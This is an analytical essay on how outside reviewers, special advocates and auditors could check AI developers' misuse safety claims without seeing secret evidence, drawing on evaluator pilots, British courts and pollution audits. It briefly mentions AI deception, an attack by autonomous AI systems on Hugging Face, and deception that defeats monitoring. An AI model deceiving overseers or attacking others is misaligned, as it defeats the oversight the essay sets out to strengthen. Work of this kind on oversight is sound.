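| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception. The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December |
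| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and pays for computing, but Transluce accepts no fee. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

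Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. If a serious problem appeared only in such a model, the public report would have to leave it out. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. Having the committee decide these disputes is better than leaving them to the project's managers, but the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

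Apollo's agreement addresses unfavourable findings more directly. The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

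### The right to describe one's own limits

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A reviewer with this right can tell readers that the developer withheld a piece of evidence, and how much that matters, even if the reviewer can't publish the evidence itself.

The agreements differ in how much of this they allow.

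| Agreement | What the developer can keep out of the review | What the reviewer can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Anything it doesn't approve in writing | The excerpts guarantee nothing, and the terms are confidential |
| METR and Anthropic, 2026 | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether important findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026 | Confidential information, and employees' statements that nobody has confirmed | How redactions and refusals to confirm affect its conclusions |
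| Transluce and OpenAI, 2026 | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might not be able to reach a conclusion. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

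Readers can use that kind of information to decide how much weight to give a review. In the invented case, a favourable review raised the lower bound of an expert's confidence in the restricted module from 0.70 to 0.85. If the reviewer discloses that it never saw the detection thresholds (item F), the expert might reasonably stay close to 0.70. Without the disclosure, the expert would trust the review too much.

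But meta-transparency doesn't show whether the missing evidence is good or bad. A developer may prefer that reviewers publicly complain about access rather than publicly report that its safeguards don't work.

### Criticism of the programme

Several safety researchers said OpenAI's programme fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

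OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and ask the company to confirm things they learn informally. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but agreed that the programme didn't meet the promise. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Anthropic hasn't shown that it can meet this standard either, since METR didn't have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models during the 11-week study.

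A reviewer doesn't always need the same access as an employee. To check whether the safeguards add 90 days to a novice's attempt, it needs the red team's records, the list of weaknesses and a chance to repeat the test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising the work this way, around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. But a reviewer with a narrow assignment could easily miss a problem that nobody thought to list, such as the contractors' unfiltered conversations. Broad access to internal messages and freedom to talk to staff are most useful for finding such problems.

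Three OpenAI employees who had worked on safety raised similar concerns after the company fired them. NPR reports that they worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors really have employee-level access.

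A reviewer learns little from employees who are unsure what they may say. The confidentiality agreement should therefore tell staff which subjects they can discuss and protect them from punishment for answering the reviewer's questions in good faith. California's protection for safety staff who report a violation to the Attorney General doesn't obviously cover what they tell a private reviewer.

### An agreement for the invented case

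The invented developer could use these examples to write a better agreement. The reviewer could publish its opinion of each public claim without approval, including a plain statement that R1 is wrong. The developer could remove only the kinds of detail both sides had listed beforehand, such as the layers affected by a weakness, the method of attack and the exact thresholds. It would have 15 working days to request redactions, after which the reviewer could publish.

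If the reviewer and the developer disagreed about a redaction, the reviewer could send the full text to a regulator that already holds the annex, such as the EU's AI Office. The regulator would need to agree to this role beforehand. The reviewer would read the list of weaknesses (item E) on the developer's premises and equipment, because every extra copy makes a leak more likely.

If the agreement delays publication to allow for repairs, the delay should cover only the details of the method the reviewer found. Suppose the reviewer finds a method that adds only 40 days to a novice's attempt, and the developer asks for 60 days to fix it. The reviewer should keep the method secret during that time. But R1 lapses as soon as anyone finds a way through that adds less than 90 days, so the developer must withdraw the claim immediately and either restrict access or show that 40 days is enough. If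 the agreement delayed the whole finding, the public would spend two months relying on a claim that both sides knew to be false. The delay should also have a fixed end date, or the developer could extend it indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

### How few reviews cover misuse

Almost none of this work has dealt with safeguards against malicious users. Anthropic's pilot report explicitly left out the risk of a model helping novices make biological weapons, and METR's later reviews covered sabotage and automated research. OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use. None of these reviewers has been asked to check a list of residual weaknesses like item E.

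The closest published example is a review of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model that people can download and modify. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious person could retrain the model to give dangerous help with biology or cyberattacks. Few organisations outside the largest AI companies could have repeated the experiments, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final tests in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

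That review covered how dangerous the model could become, which corresponds to item B in the invented case, the capability test results. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The experts judged how much it would help a novice, which also concerns item B. OpenAI mentions its work with the American and British governments' AI institutes, but its description of outside testing doesn't include what either institute concluded about OpenAI's safeguards.

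## Appointing a cleared advocate to argue against secret evidence

A cleared reviewer such as METR reads the secret evidence and gives a balanced opinion. Once the reviewer is convinced, nobody who can see the evidence has the job of arguing against it. British courts give that job to a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who challenges secret evidence on behalf of a party who can't see it. Most of these cases concern terrorism or the intelligence services, but an AI regulator could appoint a similar advocate to argue against a misuse safety case.

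### How a British court hears secret evidence

If someone sues the British government over mistreatment abroad, the evidence may include intelligence that the government can't safely disclose. It used to have one main way to protect such material, which was to ask the judge to exclude it from the case. Neither side could then use it. The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets the judge consider the material in private instead. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, describes the procedure in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022):

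1. The government usually starts by asking the court to declare that the case may involve closed (secret) material. The judge must find that this would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.
2. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate, who represents the excluded party's interests but isn't that party's lawyer in the normal sense. At this stage the two can talk freely.
3. The government gives the closed material to the court and the advocate. From then on the advocate needs permission to communicate with the excluded party or their ordinary lawyers, apart from acknowledging what they send.
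4. The advocate lists passages that the government could safely disclose, in full or as a gist. The government responds to each request, and the judge settles the remaining disagreements.
5. The court hears the open evidence with everyone present and the closed evidence without the excluded party. The advocate can question witnesses and call others.
6. The judge gives an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one. The security services check the open judgment for secrets, and the advocate can argue for moving more of the closed judgment into it.

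If the judge refuses permission to withhold a passage, the government can still keep it secret, but the judge can stop the government from relying on it. If the passage would have helped the other side, the judge can order the government to concede the point. Ouseley found no case in which the government had gone that far.

### How much the excluded party must know

The system grew out of *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), in which Britain wanted to deport a Sikh activist on national security grounds. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that some evidence had to stay secret, but said governments could not escape court control by citing national security. It pointed to a Canadian procedure in which a security-cleared lawyer questioned the government's witnesses, and Britain adopted the idea.

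*A v United Kingdom* (2009) concerned 11 people whom Britain had detained as suspected terrorists. The same court held that a special advocate couldn't do the job usefully unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. If the government alleges that a man attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can offer an alibi without knowing who informed on him, but he can do little more than deny general assertions.

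The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule a few months later in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), often called *AF (No 3)*. The case involved three men under control orders, which restricted the liberty of terrorism suspects without a criminal trial. One of them had been told that he had a "considerable jihadi pedigree", which is hard to answer except by denying it. The judges held that each man must be told enough to give effective instructions, however strong the secret evidence was.

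Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, thought experienced judges and advocates could have managed without this rule with little risk of unjust results. He still supported it, partly because suspicious facts may have an innocent explanation that only the suspect can give, and partly because the public needs to see that justice is done. Sedley, a judge in the court below, was less confident in judges and warned that it is "seductively easy" to believe a case has no answer after hearing only one side.

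In an earlier case, Lord Hoffmann had objected that such a rule would force the government either to reveal something that a judge agreed should stay secret or to lose an order that it considered necessary to protect the public. An AI developer could face a similar choice between giving a gist of its residual weaknesses and abandoning a safety claim. Baroness Hale was more hopeful, observing that authorities elsewhere often found they could disclose more when pushed.

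The rule wouldn't automatically protect outside critics of a safety case. British courts have commonly held that the standard in *AF (No 3)* doesn't apply when the excluded party is a claimant suing under the 2013 Act. An expert disputing a company's safety claims is more like that claimant than like a man under a control order. A law creating an AI advocate should therefore explicitly require a gist.

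Canada reached a similar position after its Supreme Court struck down a procedure for deporting suspected terrorists in *Charkaoui* (2007), because nobody could properly challenge the secret evidence on their behalf. Parliament added special advocates the next year, and the court upheld the new system in *Harkat* (2014). It held that the person facing deportation must receive a minimum amount of information, and that judges should generally let advocates communicate with that person unless the government shows a real risk of harmful disclosure. An AI regulator would do well to copy this second rule, because it requires the side that wants to restrict communication to justify the restriction.

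In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally hears only from the government when it considers surveillance requests. Since 2015, the court has had to appoint an outside adviser when a request raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. Advisers can argue for privacy and civil liberties or provide technical expertise, but they don't represent the target, who usually doesn't know about the request.

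### Whether special advocates make a difference

Courts received 54 applications to use the British procedure in the five years to June 2018 and granted most of them. By then, no damages claim had gone to a full trial, mainly because the parties settled. The settlement terms are confidential, so these figures don't show how often an advocate changed the result.

In one case that is encouraging for AI, a campaign group challenged the licensing of arms sales to Saudi Arabia and won in the Court of Appeal. Courts normally presume that officials have acted properly, and Ouseley concluded that the group could overcome this presumption only because the judges considered closed material. The group was disputing an official decision, not defending itself against an accusation, so its position was similar to that of outside experts who might dispute a regulator's acceptance of a safety case.

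Special advocates have been some of the system's harshest critics. In 2010, three of them described the difficulties of the work to Parliament, in evidence that *Control Orders* (Worthington, 2010) reproduces. *Government has still not made case for "inherently unfair" secret trials* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2012) reports that, two years later, special advocates opposed extending closed hearings to most civil cases. A joint committee of the Lords and Commons was also unpersuaded that a significant number of cases needed closed hearings.

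In 2021, 33 advocates sent Ouseley a joint submission, which UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) introduces. As a judge, Ouseley had ruled that AF received enough protection, before the House of Lords adopted the stricter rule. His review concluded that the 2013 Act was achieving its aims and that many cases could not have been fairly tried or defended without it, but he took several of the advocates' complaints seriously.

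Without instructions from the excluded person, advocates can expose contradictions and unreliable sources, but they can't supply an explanation that only that person knows. Ouseley replied that the person often couldn't help with the closed issues anyway. Advocates can ask to communicate with the person, but their requests normally go to the government, which is usually their opponent. Advocates said replies often came too late to be useful. The government complained that advocates were using the requests to try to get closed material disclosed, and that checking them took a lot of time.

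**Lack of experts.** Advocates may call expert witnesses, but they described this power as largely illusory. Ouseley found only one case in which they had used it. He recorded the complaint but didn't recommend a remedy.

The advocates said that government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents and leave the advocate to argue for the release of harmless parts. This left the excluded party with less information during the short period when it could talk freely with the advocate. The government blamed delays in disclosure on excessive requests from advocates. Ouseley couldn't determine who was at fault, but recommended clearer guidance to encourage early disclosure.

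The complaint about poor support had the strongest evidence behind it. While the bill was going through Parliament, ministers had promised a searchable database of summaries of closed judgments, but advocates never got a working one. The Royal Courts of Justice had a library of closed judgments, but it was mostly on paper with no search system, and no advocate, government lawyer or judge had used it.

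In April 2024, 25 special advocates told the Attorney General that they wouldn't accept new appointments until the government fixed the system. They were most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and their pay scale hadn't changed since 2001, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). The UK Government defended closed hearings as a proper balance between open justice and national security. It published its response to the Ouseley review on 29 May 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved, according to the Law Gazette. McCullough (2024), an advocate with more than 20 years in the role, was unimpressed and wanted concrete changes before returning (*Washed-up*). The Attorney General has since appointed new advocates, including Jonathan Metzer (1 Crown Office Row, *Jonathan Metzer appointed to Panel of Special Advocates*, 2025).

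An advocate in an AI safety case would depend less on one person's knowledge than an advocate in a British court does. A suspect may be the only person who knows where he was on a certain date, but many biologists could explain why a test of an AI model was too easy. If the advocate can consult a cleared biologist, the restrictions on talking to outsiders do much less damage. But a lack of experts would be even more serious than it is in a British court.

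### Designing the role for a misuse case

A special advocate assigned to the hypothetical developer's safety case would have the same task as OpenAI's in-house dissenters, but would be as independent as the verifier in New York's proposed bill.

| Part of the role | Britain | Proposal for an AI misuse case |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | The Attorney General, a member of the government, appoints the advocate, and public money pays for the work | A panel independent of the developer and the regulator appoints the advocate. A fixed levy on developers pays |
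| Clearance | The government vets advocates and checks whether earlier cases create a risk of leaks | The regulator clears a pool of advocates and experts before any case begins |
| Experts and tests | The advocate may call experts but rarely does | The advocate can choose cleared biologists and security testers, and have them test the model |
| Questions | The advocate can question witnesses and ask for more disclosure | The developer must answer in writing within five working days |
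| Result | The judge explains the decision in open and closed judgments | The regulator answers each objection, and the advocate can publish a dissent |

The developer gains if the advocate is overworked or inexperienced, so the levy should go into a common fund, and no company should be able to reduce its payment after an awkward case.

The duty to answer needs a penalty. If the developer refuses to answer a question about claim R1 (the 90-day delay), the regulator should treat R1 as unproven. This adapts the British rule that a party can't rely on material it wrongly withholds. The developer could still protect an especially dangerous detail, but it couldn't use that detail to prove R1.

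An advocate has a duty to attack the safety case, so a published dissent by itself reveals little about whether the case is sound. Readers should look at the particular objections and the regulator's answers. The advocate should also be free to drop an argument publicly, because a statement that they tested a claim and found no good objection would be more informative than a long list of weak objections.

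Appointing an advocate for every safety case would take a lot of staff time. Suppose a regulator receives 40 annexes a year, and an advocate and two experts each spend six weeks on every one. That is 720 weeks of work, which would require about 16 full-time people working 44 weeks a year. If the regulator appointed them only when an outsider raised a specific objection that depended on withheld evidence, and this happened in ten of the 40 cases, it would need about four people. These figures are invented, but some kind of filter would probably be necessary.

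### What outside biologists would need to know about item E

Suppose the invented developer gives outside biologists this gist of item E, its list of residual weaknesses:

> We have considered all known weaknesses and are satisfied that they do not undermine our conclusion.

This is as unhelpful as the allegation about a "jihadi pedigree", because the biologists can say they disagree but can't tell the advocate what to look for.

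From the better public paragraph drafted earlier, a security engineer would know to ask about combinations of weaknesses and the narrow margin in R1. A biologist also needs to know how the developer decided what counted as useful help, so the gist should add something like this:

> We measured how long a novice would take to collect 60 useful answers. We counted an answer only if it dealt with the whole request. The graders had no laboratory experience and used a checklist.

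These sentences give the biologists something to dispute without identifying a weakness, a method of attack or a subject on which the model gives dangerous help. The biologists might object that an incomplete answer can be enough for a novice to continue, and that graders without laboratory experience wouldn't recognise this. They could then ask the advocate to find the incomplete answers in the red team's records and have a cleared biologist regrade them.

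Suppose the cleared biologist finds one useful incomplete answer for every three complete ones. In the developer's test, a novice using the most effective method needed 125 days to get 60 answers, a delay of 95 days beyond the 30 needed without safeguards. Counting the incomplete answers, the novice would have 80 useful answers after 125 days and would reach 60 after about 94 days. The delay would be about 64 days, so R1 would fail.

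The developer might reply that the regraded answers repeat information from the complete ones. The advocate could check that too, and the regulator would have to decide who was right. The biologists could win without learning which safeguards the red team got past.

The developer might argue that even this gist reveals too much. The advocate could then propose different wording, and the regulator would choose between the versions. If no safe wording gave the biologists enough information, the regulator would have to decide whether to accept R1 without their help. Following *AF (No 3)*, it should refuse if the safety case depends decisively on evidence that outsiders have had no real chance to challenge.

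### Where the comparison is weak

A special advocate normally represents a particular person, but AI misuse could harm any member of the public. The public as a whole can't instruct an advocate, and its members may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A scientific academy could choose a few biologists to instruct the advocate and consider objections from anyone else. The American surveillance advisers show that an advocate can work without a client, but someone should still supply knowledge the advocate lacks.

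A review of an AI safety case may also have no judge. In a British case, the judge is independent of both sides and can reject the government's reasons for secrecy. An AI regulator may have approved the developer's previous model, and so be reluctant to admit that it missed something. A small independent tribunal could rule on disputed gists and unanswered questions. The Mothers for Peace cases suggest that American legislators would have to pass a law granting the right to a closed hearing.

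A regulator's investigation may resemble a public inquiry more than a trial. In November 2025 Lord Turnbull, who chairs the inquiry into whether the British authorities could have prevented the 1998 Omagh bombing, refused requests from bereaved families and survivors for special advocates. In the Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *Ruling on the applications for the appointment of special advocates*, he concluded that he had no power to bring them in. He would have refused anyway, because he thought the inquiry's own lawyers could test the secret evidence just as well and keep talking to the families afterwards, and that special advocates would duplicate this work at considerable cost.

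An AI regulator with enough skilled, independent staff could make the same argument. It would be much less convincing from a regulator with four specialists to read 40 annexes. Some of the Omagh families also wanted someone to watch for the inquiry's own mistakes. Turnbull didn't think that justified the expense, but an AI regulator that makes a mistake about a model already on sale may have to correct it before anyone exploits the model's weakness.

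Speed may be the hardest problem. A British court usually examines past events and can spend months on disclosure. The invented developer patches its safeguards daily, and R1 lapses after six months unless there is a new test. If a dispute takes five months, the advocate may win an argument about safeguards that no longer exist. The regulator could limit disputes to six weeks and let the same advocate follow the safety case through later versions.

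That advocate would know about unresolved weaknesses almost all the time, so could never go back to talking freely with the outside biologists. As a partial solution, British courts sometimes allow two special advocates, one who reads the closed material and one who stays in contact with the excluded party. For an AI safety case, the second advocate could read only the public version and the gists, discuss each update with the biologists, and pass their questions to the first.

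## Using a third party's attestation in place of published evidence

A special advocate may need weeks or months to contest a safety case. Many readers only need to know whether a particular statement is true, such as the invented developer's claim that it fixes every breach within its published limit. An attestation may be enough for them. This is a signed statement by an independent party, usually an auditor, that it checked a claim against stated criteria. The auditor examines the evidence but publishes only its conclusion.

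### What an attestation covers

Suppose an auditor signs this statement about R1, the claim that the safeguards add at least 90 days to a novice's attempt:

> We examined the developer's claim that, between 1 March and 31 May, release 12 of its safeguards added at least 90 days to a novice's attempt. We applied the counting rules in the public version. We read all of the red team's records and repeated a fifth of its tests. In our opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects. We did not assess whether the counting rules are suitable, or whether 90 days is long enough. The developer chose us and paid us a fixed fee.

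An experienced reader can tell from the words "in our opinion" how much work the auditor did. ISAE 3000, the international standard for checking things other than past financial statements, allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state an opinion that the claim is correct. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and says only that nothing came to its attention to suggest that the claim is wrong. A hurried reader could easily mistake one statement for the other.

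"Material" is also a technical word. In a text on government accounts, the Illinois General Assembly uses the American accountants' definition of an examination, which aims for reasonable assurance that the subject is free from "material misstatement". An error is material if it could change a reader's decision. The red team measured a delay of 95 days, so an error of six days would be material to R1, though the same error wouldn't be material if the team had measured 200 days.

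The criteria an auditor applies can matter more than the auditor's opinion. In the earlier example, counting incomplete answers as useful cut the delay to about 64 days, but an auditor who applied the developer's rule, which ignores incomplete answers, could still honestly attest to R1. The developer should therefore publish its counting rules in full, because outsiders can dispute them without seeing the evidence.

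The period matters because the developer patches its safeguards daily. This attestation says nothing about June.

### A detailed report and a short one

Companies that store other companies' data already use attestations in this way. A bank that wants to use a cloud service needs to know whether it is secure, but the provider doesn't want to publish its defences. The provider instead hires an accounting firm to produce a SOC 2 report, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report describes the system, lists its controls (such as who may open a database), and explains how the auditor tested each control and what the result was. The bank usually has to sign a confidentiality agreement to read it.

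A SOC 3 report summarizes the same kind of audit for the general public. It contains the auditor's opinion, the company's statement and a short description of the system, but leaves out the individual tests and their results.

SOC 2 reports also come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. An AI developer should choose Type 2, because a classifier that was running on the day of the audit may have been off for half of the accounts a week earlier.

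The hypothetical developer could give the detailed report to a regulator and publish the short one. But the short report should disclose more than a SOC 3 report, which doesn't show the public how many tests failed. An auditor may find three failures, decide that they don't change the overall opinion, and sign. The short version of an AI attestation should say how many failures there were, which public claims they affected and why the auditor still accepted those claims, none of which would identify a weakness.

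### How much to believe an auditor

A reader can calculate how much an attestation should raise their confidence in a claim. Suppose the reader thinks a claim is 80 per cent likely to be true, and the auditor passes 95 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Out of 100 similar claims, 80 are true and the auditor passes 76 of them. The other 20 are false and the auditor passes 6 of them. Of the 82 claims the auditor passes, 76 are true, so the reader's confidence should rise to 76/82, or about 93 per cent.

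Now suppose a second auditor passes 90 per cent of false claims. It would pass 18 of the 20, and the reader's confidence should rise only to 76/94, or about 81 per cent. Its statement would be almost worthless, even if it were identical to the first auditor's.

The strict reader described earlier needed 95 per cent confidence in the restricted module. To reach that from 80 per cent confidence, the reader would need an auditor who passes at most 20 per cent of false claims.

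Auditors don't publish the share of errors they miss, and few could calculate it. A regulator could estimate it by giving the auditor 20 claims, each with a deliberate error. If the auditor missed six of the errors, the best estimate would be 30 per cent, but with so few claims the true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 54 per cent. The reader's confidence would then be between 88 and 97 per cent. That range is wide, but still far better than a guess based on the auditor's reputation.

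### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Starting in 1996, the state required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

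*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes third-party pollution audits that worked badly. Plants could buy a report for as little as $200, less than it cost to take the measurements. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for one important air pollutant, but independent engineers measured the same plants and found 59 per cent over it. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of their readings just under the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good.

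The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
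- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of all readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just the result of better auditors joining. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

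The published figures imply that auditors under the old system passed roughly 65 per cent of the readings that should have failed, while those under the new system passed 14 per cent. At these rates, and again assuming that auditors pass 95 per cent of true claims, an attestation would raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 80 per cent to about 85 per cent under the old system and 96 per cent under the new one.

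Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, repeat measurements alone wouldn't help much if auditors could still win new customers by being known for leniency. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

An AI regulator would find some of this hard to copy. Random assignment needs a pool of auditors, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can test safeguards against biological misuse. Pollution can also be measured and compared with a legal limit, whereas an AI developer may set its own threshold and choose how to measure it. But random repeat tests should be feasible with only two or three qualified teams. The developer would have to keep a copy of release 12, or the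 second team would be testing different safeguards.

### An auditor with a valuable client

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took the specialist off Enron's business.

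The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* uses Andersen's collapse to argue that auditors have a strong reason to be careful, since one fraud can destroy them. But Andersen faced that danger all along and still signed off on the accounts. It received its fees every year, while the damage to its reputation was uncertain and far off.

Companies often pay for their own credit ratings, and these ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

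After Enron, Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, with powers to investigate and fine them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

### Assurance levels for AI companies

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of AI companies. Its main proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers misuse and other risks and defines four AI Assurance Levels.

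| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of the model with safeguards on and off, and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Internal documents, staff interviews and repeats of some internal tests | Problems in systems it didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
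| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to models, records and safety discussions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Completely new ways to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't count level 1 as an audit. In their example of a level 1 conclusion, the auditor "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability in three weeks, which is the wording of limited assurance.

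Level 1 would be too weak for R1, because the auditor would have to accept much of what the developer said about its safeguards. At level 2, the auditor could repeat some of the red team's tests and check that customers get the same model the auditor tested. The auditor would have discovered that Anthropic's classifiers weren't running on contractors' conversations only if it happened to examine contractors' accounts. The developer should therefore publish a list of the systems the auditor sampled along with the level.

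In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might become so in 2027 with enough investment. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic resembled level 2 in its length and interviews, but it concerned automated research, not misuse.

The proposal addresses incentives by making auditors disclose their financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and limiting moves between auditors and the companies they audit. From level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created after Enron. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that independent payment and repeat tests would be valuable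 at the lower levels too, where most audits will probably take place.

### Audits of a company's own promises

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first American state law to require audits of frontier AI developers. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it from the RAISE Act during negotiations.

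This kind of audit checks whether a company kept its promises. If the invented developer's framework requires a new red-team test every six months, the auditor can confirm that the test took place. But if the framework sets the threshold for acceptable risk too high, the developer could pass the audit with a model that is too dangerous to sell.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says officials also receive only the redacted version, and no state body has an explicit right to the full one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the developer must give officials the audit report, but doesn't mention redactions. If DLA Piper is right, the public would rely on an auditor whose full findings officials might never read. The law requires auditors to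 be qualified and free of specified conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor. Gujarat had rules much like these before the experiment.

Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing unresolved risks. It suggests they review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential. Companies have good reason to take that advice, but an auditor who can't see a document because it's privileged should say so in the attestation.

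California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register that AI auditors must join by 2029 to carry out the audits the law covers. Each audit report must include a signed statement that the auditor followed the law's rules. This attestation covers how the auditor did the work and doesn't establish that the model is safe. The law bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended the ban to 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to stop auditors from going easy on a future employer.

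### Licensing the verifiers

The other Californian law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), covers "independent verification organizations", which would identify measures for assessing the risks of AI models and carry out the assessments. The state must begin work on choosing and regulating these organizations by January 2028.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create a national system of audits and verification. BillTrack50 explains that large developers would need yearly audits of whether they followed their frameworks. Very large developers would also need licensed verifiers to assess whether the frameworks adequately reduced catastrophic risk. A Commerce Department official would license the verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the official's rules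 would have to cover conflicts of interest, funding sources and the grounds for losing a licence.

Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, wants verifiers to compete and to lose their licences if their work fails in practice. Competition could produce better tests, but Gujarat's auditors competed largely by offering cheap and favourable reports, even though the regulator could remove their certificates. Judging a verifier by results would also be hard when the harm is a rare catastrophe. A careless verifier might approve bad safeguards for ten years before anyone used a model to cause mass casualties. To discover the carelessness sooner, the licensing office would need to repeat the verifier's tests itself.

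### Publishing a hash of the withheld text

Cryptography can help with the smaller problem of stopping a developer from quietly rewriting its secret evidence. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

For redaction E1, which hides how the red team got past the safeguards, the developer would:

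1. add a long random number to the hidden passage
2. calculate the hash of the two together and print it beside the redaction mark
3. store the passage and the random number safely
4. publish both when it releases the passage, so that anyone can recalculate the hash and compare

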